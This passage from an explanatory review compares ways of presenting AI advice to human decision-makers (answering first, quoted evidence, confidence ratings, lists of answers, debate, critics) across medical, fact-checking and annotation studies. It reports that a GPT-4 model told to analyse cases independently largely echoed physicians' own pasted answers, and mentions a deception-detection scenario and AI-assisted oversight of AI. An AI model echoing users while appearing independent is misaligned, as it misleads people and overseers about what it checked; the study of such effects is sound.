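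Seeing the AI's suggestion before judging, rather than after, made almost no difference for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI marked one of these, the suggestion-first group reported it 67 percent of the time and the judgement-first group 65 percent. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. The radiologists may have examined the urgent findings carefully whatever the AI showed.

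People also tended to keep their first answer in larger datasets. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. People adopted the AI's advice only 34 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong. These rates are similar to those Schemmer and colleagues found for hotel reviews, and suggest that people reject bad advice partly because they reject most advice.

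### When the AI sees the person's answer first

With a language model, the order can also change the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians, who had an hour to diagnose up to six patients from written descriptions. The researchers instructed a version of GPT-4 to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's, and comment on where they disagreed.

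Physicians who answered first with conventional resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, scored 75 percent, then raised their score to 82 percent with the AI. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before answering scored 85 percent. The AI alone scored 87 percent.

The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but this does not show that they are equally good. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, and the confidence interval ran from a 1.7-point advantage for judging first to a 7.6-point advantage for seeing the AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most for a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

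Judging first also affected the AI's answers, because physicians in that group pasted their own answers into the system together with the case. The researchers had told the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it did not always do so. Everett and colleagues compared 29 of the AI's analyses from each group with physicians' first answers to the same cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when it had received the physician's answers, compared with 3 percent when it had not. The recommended next steps overlapped completely 52 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent.

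The researchers made this comparison after noticing the pattern in transcripts, and the sample covered only two patients. Still, the difference between 14 out of 29 and 1 out of 29 is hard to attribute to chance. The AI's second opinion seems to have partly repeated the physician's initial opinion. A physician could mistake this for independent confirmation, and would also be less likely to learn of a diagnosis they had missed.

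It also makes the two orders harder to compare, because physicians in the two groups received different advice. Software can avoid the problem by having the AI save its finished analysis before it receives the person's answer.

### When the order matters

Whether judging first raises average accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose it adds *g* percentage points when suggestions are wrong and costs *l* points when they are right. It then raises average accuracy only if the share of wrong suggestions is greater than

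*l* / (*g* + *l*)

The table applies this formula to three experiments. For the meal experiment, the figures cover all three forms of cognitive forcing, and the loss is inferred from the averages.

| Experiment | Change when the AI was wrong | Change when the AI was right | Share of wrong suggestions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, right ingredient | +19 points | about −5 points | 21% |
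| Yan, plan and reason | +16 points | −1 point | 6% |
| Fogliato and colleagues, least disputed findings | +4 points | −2 points | 33% |

The thresholds are rough because the estimated losses are uncertain. In Yan's experiment, where half of the advice was misleading, judging first raised accuracy by almost 8 points on average. If only 10 percent had been misleading, the same effects would have raised it by less than 1 point. If judging first instead lowers accuracy by 12 points when the advice is sound, which is near the limit of what is consistent with Yan's data, it would have lowered overall accuracy by about 9 points with 10 percent misleading advice.

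This helps explain why judging first did not raise physicians' scores in the trial with GPT-4. The AI was usually right, so they had few bad suggestions to catch. But another experiment, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, found that physicians performed best when they saw the AI's advice after making an initial diagnosis. They had to think aloud as they worked, which may have led them to consider the advice more carefully.

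Judging first can be worthwhile even when it lowers average accuracy, if wrong suggestions do enough harm. But the AI can still influence how people judge later cases. In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, participants always answered before seeing the AI's answer, but their initial answers on later faces still shifted towards the AI's bias.

### The cost in time

Judging first took relatively little extra time. The veterinary radiologists spent about 190 seconds per image in both groups, although individual averages ranged from about one minute to more than six. Physicians using GPT-4 averaged 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's answer first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers removed six people who had not followed the instructions, the judgement-first average rose to 723 seconds, significantly longer than the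 AI-first average.

The radiologists who saw the AI's suggestion second nevertheless felt that it slowed them down. They gave an average rating of 2.5 on a seven-point scale when asked whether it made them faster, compared with 4.2 in the group that saw the suggestion first.

Judging first is likely to add more time in annotation tasks where suggestions save a lot of manual work, such as the video labelling described earlier. A volunteer would have to label each video by hand and then review the AI's version as well.

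Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only on the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision. An annotation project could require annotators to answer before seeing the AI's answer in cases where the AI is often wrong, and on a random sample of other cases. It could also use the annotators' first answers from that sample to test the AI fairly.

Another option is never to show people the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decides. This resembles the independent verification that Statistics Sweden adopted for its coders.

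The researchers simulated this method with people's unaided answers from the ten datasets. In all ten, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by an average of about 4.5 percentage points. When the first person was wrong and the AI was right, the second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time, about twice as often as people changed their own answers in response to correct advice.

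The method was worse than AI advice at catching the AI's mistakes. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received advice. The method also needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task, and that person has to be reasonably good at the task. On fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51 percent of the time, the method did worse than some versions of AI advice with explanations. And if the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks at the case again.

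## Showing evidence, confidence or alternatives instead of a single answer

Besides asking people to judge before they see the AI's answer, designers can change what the AI shows. In the hotel example, the software could highlight the words about bookkeeping without proposing a label. It could also show "receptionist" with 60 percent confidence, or list both "receptionist" and "bookkeeping clerk". These options all give the reviewer more to consider than a single answer, but they take time to read, and some could make a wrong answer more convincing.

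### Ten versions of a fact-check

Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of the screen used in the fact-checking task described earlier. Online workers judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The ground truth was the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers.

The AI assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied out the most relevant quotes, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and used the most common verdict. The assistant's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict.

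One group of raters had no help. Eight groups saw different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence. Another group saw a "debate" of two full outputs, one for the claim that the sentence was accurate and one against it. Each group had about 72 people.

The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of them.

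| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(One chart caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3 percent. The statistical appendix gives 67.3, which also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45 percent is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

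Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. Raters in this group saw the quotes but not the AI's verdict. They did 8 points better than unaided raters when the verdict was right and 2.5 points better when it was wrong, though the second difference could be due to chance. Quotes can help even when the verdict is wrong, because the AI may have found the right page and misread it.

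Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdict did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Every version of the assistant carried warnings that it could be misleading, but they did not prevent those losses.

In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their answers right. Those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

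### When raters gain practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated part of the experiment with the same pool of raters, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences had risen from 67.3 to 74.1 percent, slightly above what raters had reached with quoted evidence in the first experiment. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent.

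Practice is a plausible reason for the change. Raters who have learned to search well can find useful pages without help. They also have less to gain from the AI's verdicts on these sentences, so being drawn towards those verdicts does more harm. But the researchers did not assign practice at random, so other changes in the pool of raters may have contributed.

The original benefit may also have been partly luck. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with the same unaided group. Even if none of them worked, chance would make at least one look as good as evidence did in up to about one in five such experiments. Among raters who could earn the bonus, accuracy was 72.4 percent with evidence and 68.9 percent without help, but the difference was not significant.

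These doubts also apply to the paper's best overall result. Sending the cases on which the AI was unsure to unaided raters raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences to 89.3 percent, and sending them to raters who saw evidence raised it to 91.3 percent. But the raters who saw evidence had more practice, because the researchers opened that round to people from the earlier experiments. In the later wave, where both groups came from the same practised pool, accuracy was 90.3 percent with unaided raters and 90.5 percent with raters who saw evidence. Most of the two-point gain may therefore have come from practice.

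This matters for human supervision of AI because developers use people's ratings to train and test their models. If a rater approves a false sentence because an AI fact-checker did, the developer may reward a model for writing it. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that supervision becomes harder as AI systems become more capable relative to their overseers. They propose using AI to help people supervise AI, which they call amplified oversight. If the right form of help depends on a rater's skill, developers will have to keep comparing aided raters with unaided ones. Otherwise, they could keep using a display that helped raters when they were new but now makes them less accurate.

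As AI becomes more capable, people also have less to add. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from science to detecting deception. The AI was right on 68.9 percent of the questions, and a majority vote of people was right on 49.9 percent. The AI was wrong and the majority right on only 8.9 percent. Sending people the questions on which the AI's confidence was low raised accuracy to 69.3 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

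### Why explanations often fail

Showing people an AI's explanation often doesn't help them notice its mistakes, even though a wrong answer ought to have a weak explanation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made decisions about tutoring. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people working alone, whether the suggestions came as labels alone, written reasoning or highlighted text. With labels alone, tutors were wrong in 66 percent of these cases and online workers in 76 percent.

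*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more. Links to sources encouraged people to accept right answers and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones. This is consistent with the fact-checking experiment, where quoted evidence worked better than reasoning.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. Many explanations take about as much effort to check as the task itself. For example, when an AI explains its answer to a question about a passage, someone checking the explanation has to read the passage, and could then answer the question without the AI. On this account, explanations reduce overreliance only if they make checking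 much easier.

The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance. Following a coloured line and looking for a broken wall is much quicker than tracing a path through a maze that size. Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route but were harder to check, and they worked no better than no explanation.

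Higher pay also reduced overreliance when 114 people solved large mazes for either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer. The bonus in the fact-checking experiment had no such effect, possibly because a careful person can always find the broken wall in a maze, while a fact-checker can read every quote and still be unsure.

In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as a sign that people will not follow an AI when they know it is wrong. But software that can mark exactly where an answer goes wrong could also reject that answer, so few real systems could offer this display.

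A highlighted route is also unusually good evidence, because the answer is right if the route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. An explanation for "receptionist", however, might correctly quote the words about answering phones but leave out the bookkeeping, and a reviewer could check every word of it without finding a mistake.

Quoted evidence in the fact-checking experiment probably made checking easier, because raters did not have to find the pages themselves. The screen showed no verdict, so they also had no answer to accept without reading the evidence. However, every form of help increased the time raters spent per sentence, and quoted evidence took longer than some of the others. Search results alone took longest, perhaps because raters had to work out which results were relevant.

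Explanations worked better in a medical experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and images. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer, which gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

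Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. Their figures give this limited support, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30 percent) as with the standard answer (25 to 31 percent). The group that saw reasoning also received better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80 percent of cases when asked to reason and 75 percent otherwise. The group's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for the quality of the advice, but disappeared when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format.

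### Confidence scores and traffic lights

A confidence score is quicker to read than an explanation, but like hedged wording, it helps only if it is reliable. In Xu and colleagues' deception-detection tests, the AI's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

Even informative confidence scores can fail to change behaviour. The fact-checking AI's confidence matched its accuracy fairly well, and the screen labelled each score as low, medium or high. Yet when the verdict was wrong, raters who saw it with its confidence score, but without evidence or reasoning, did significantly worse than unaided raters. Unaided raters were right more often than the AI on these sentences, so raters who disagreed with the AI would usually have done better to keep their own answer. But to know this, a rater who saw "low" would also have needed to know their own accuracy.

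A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave doctors more guidance about when to be suspicious of AI recommendations. Its 72 participants, all physicians trained in AI, assessed six fictitious patients. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each patient, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

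The design combined a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark with two cues specific to each patient, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light in matching colours. The researchers calculated the rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families. Physicians in the control group saw the same recommendations without these additions.

Reviewers who did not know the physicians' groups scored the answers. Physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, an earlier trial by the same team, found that wrong recommendations lowered scores by 14 points. Showing the ratings may have prevented about half of the harm from wrong recommendations, although the two trials used different versions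 of ChatGPT and different participants.

The trial tested both parts together, so the benefit could have come from either. The traffic light also gave physicians a second opinion from three other models, so it changed more than the presentation. Its value depends on whether those models detect bad advice. Errors that researchers inserted deliberately may have been easier to detect than ChatGPT's own mistakes, which other language models might also make. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could turn green for a wrong diagnosis, and physicians might then trust that diagnosis more than if they had seen only ChatGPT's answer.

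The overall score also does not show how physicians responded to correct recommendations. A false red light could make them reject good advice. As with judging first, the nudge would probably help less if the AI were usually right.

### Several answers instead of one

Another approach is to show several possible answers. The person then has to choose, and may notice an option they would otherwise have missed. The simplest version always lists the same number of answers. A more elaborate version, called conformal prediction, lists more answers when the AI is less certain.

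To build such lists, the designer chooses how often they should contain the right answer, say 90 percent of the time. The designer then tests the AI on cases with known answers and records the probability it gave to each correct answer. Suppose that probability was at least 0.2 in 90 percent of cases. For a new case, the software lists every answer with a probability of at least 0.2. If the AI gives "receptionist" 0.55 and "bookkeeping clerk" 0.30, the reviewer sees both. If it gives "receptionist" 0.95, the reviewer sees only that label. The lists will contain the right answer about 90 percent of the time if the new cases resemble the test cases.

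In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024), Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested a refined version of this method with 450 people. The tasks were naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 always saw three possible answers, and 50 saw lists of varying length. Both kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often.

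On all three tasks, people were significantly more accurate with lists of varying length than with lists that always had three answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1 percent of the time with the varying lists and 55.4 percent with the three-answer lists. The varying lists clearly saved time when people classified names, but not on the other two tasks.

The lists helped most when they contained only one answer, so much of their benefit may come from helping people recognize when they can safely accept a single suggestion. The experiment had no group that always received a single suggestion, so it does not show whether lists are better than that more usual design. People with lists would have done better on the emotion questions by always choosing the AI's top answer, which was right 67.2 percent of the time.

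A list also doesn't show which of its answers is most likely. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that this makes it unclear how a rational person should use the list. If it contains "receptionist" and "bookkeeping clerk", the reviewer knows that one of them is probably right but needs other information to choose between them. Adding probabilities would help the reviewer choose, but would also draw attention back to the top answer.

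People shown more than one answer may still focus on the first. Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the AI was least sure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the AI's own 37.7 percent. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the AI answered correctly and a non-significant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. The researchers noticed that people anchored on the first answer and discounted the second, even when the second was right.

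Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance, but accuracy did not fall when the AI was wrong. Quoted evidence produced a similar pattern in the fact-checking experiment, and Jain and colleagues called it ideal. Showing two answers seems to have helped people mainly by giving them a correct one to adopt, and it did not clearly help them reject the AI's mistakes.

Longer lists did worse in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. One group of radiologists saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. Doctors normally reason in a similar way, and often recommend it to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early. The group was only 2.5 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

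When the first of the five diagnoses listed was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer in 63 to 80 percent of cases, compared with 25 to 31 percent for a wrong standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options make the list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for others. This may explain why the radiologists overlooked diagnoses missing from the list, but not why they chose the wrong first diagnosis over the alternatives below it.

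The comparison is also uneven. GPT-4's first diagnosis was right in 65 percent of cases when it wrote a list and in 75 percent when it gave a standard answer, so the two formats' wrong answers came from partly different patients. On the cases where every format was equally right or wrong, radiologists who were shown lists scored 96 percent, the highest of any group.

Designers can also show separate opinions from several AI systems. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made more accurate decisions on two of three tasks when they saw three AI opinions instead of one. When they predicted income, accuracy was 73.7 percent with three opinions and 70.6 percent with one. Five opinions gave no further benefit. Some participants said they changed their answer when all three systems disagreed with them, which is sensible only if the systems do not tend to make the same mistakes.

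### Arguments, questions and critiques

All of these lists still start from the AI's view of what is likely. In 2023, Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", in which the person chooses which possibilities to consider and the AI gives evidence for and against each one. In the hotel case, the reviewer could ask about "bookkeeping clerk", and the AI, without recommending a label, would point out that the respondent mentions bookkeeping but describes it as only some of the work.

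In the debate condition of the fact-checking experiment, raters read opposing cases and scored 64.9 percent, the lowest of the ten groups, although the difference from unaided raters could be due to chance. They agreed with wrong verdicts no more often than unaided raters did, but they did not benefit from right ones either. Jain and colleagues suggest that many raters ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest form of help. The model also had no training in arguing for both sides.

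This only partly tested Miller's proposal, because each side of the debate ended in a verdict and raters could not choose what to ask about. According to Jain and colleagues, other experiments found that debate helps when the AI has information the person judging the debate lacks, but helps little otherwise. They also cite research in which arguments for and against an answer reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

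An AI can also ask people smaller questions and let them supply the answers. Xu and colleagues tested this on the same hard questions as the two-answer display. GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, gave people the parts it was unsure about, and combined all the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and 10 points on questions that required web searches, but fell by 42 points on difficult science questions. Each figure is based on few questions, because the 122 questions in the test were spread across eight datasets.

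The method did not help people detect deception. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting deceptively, the model tended to produce questions about gardening. Its questions never covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people could answer all of them correctly and still miss any deception. A reviewer who receives questions from an AI thus depends on those questions covering the right issues, much as an annotator depends on the category scheme.

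An AI critic reverses the usual roles by looking for mistakes in existing work. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that points out bugs in code, was better at finding problems than individual people. Jain and colleagues note that people working with it did not surpass CriticGPT alone. CriticGPT also faced a trade-off, since a critic that finds more real problems tends to report more imaginary ones. Reviewers who trust such a critic could correct more errors but also change more work that was right.

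### Comparing the designs

The next table shows what happened with each design when the AI was right and when it was wrong. "Overall" marks results that cover both, and a dash marks a missing time comparison.

| Design and task | Compared with | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted evidence, fact-checking | No AI | 8 points more accurate | No significant change | Longer |
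| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, fact-checking | No AI | About 15 points more accurate | About 16 points less accurate | Longer |
| Debate, fact-checking | No AI | No significant change | No significant change | Longer |
| Two likely answers, mixed questions | No AI | 17 points more accurate | No significant change | – |
| Five diagnoses, radiology | Standard answer | Followed 75–88% of the time, against 81–90% | Followed 63–80% of the time, against 25–31% | – |
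| Lists of varying length, three tasks | Three answers every time | More accurate overall | More accurate overall | No consistent difference |
| Accuracy rating and traffic light, diagnosis | Same advice without them | 7.6 points higher overall | 7.6 points higher overall | – |

Whether it is better to show only quoted evidence depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the fact-checking experiment, when the AI was right, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict were about 7 points more accurate than those who saw only evidence. When it was wrong, they were about 19 points less accurate. By the same calculation as for judging first, evidence alone is better if more than about 26 percent of the AI's verdicts are wrong. The AI was wrong on 39.5 percent of the 280 hardest sentences, so evidence alone was the better choice for those.

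Only 12.3 percent of the AI's verdicts were wrong across all 1,918 sentences. If the same effects held for the whole set, raters would do better with the full output. But Jain and colleagues found that even aided raters could not match the AI alone on the whole set, so a project that wanted accuracy would have little reason to send them the easy sentences. If it sends them only the sentences on which the AI is unsure, wrong verdicts will be common, and hiding the verdict will be most useful.
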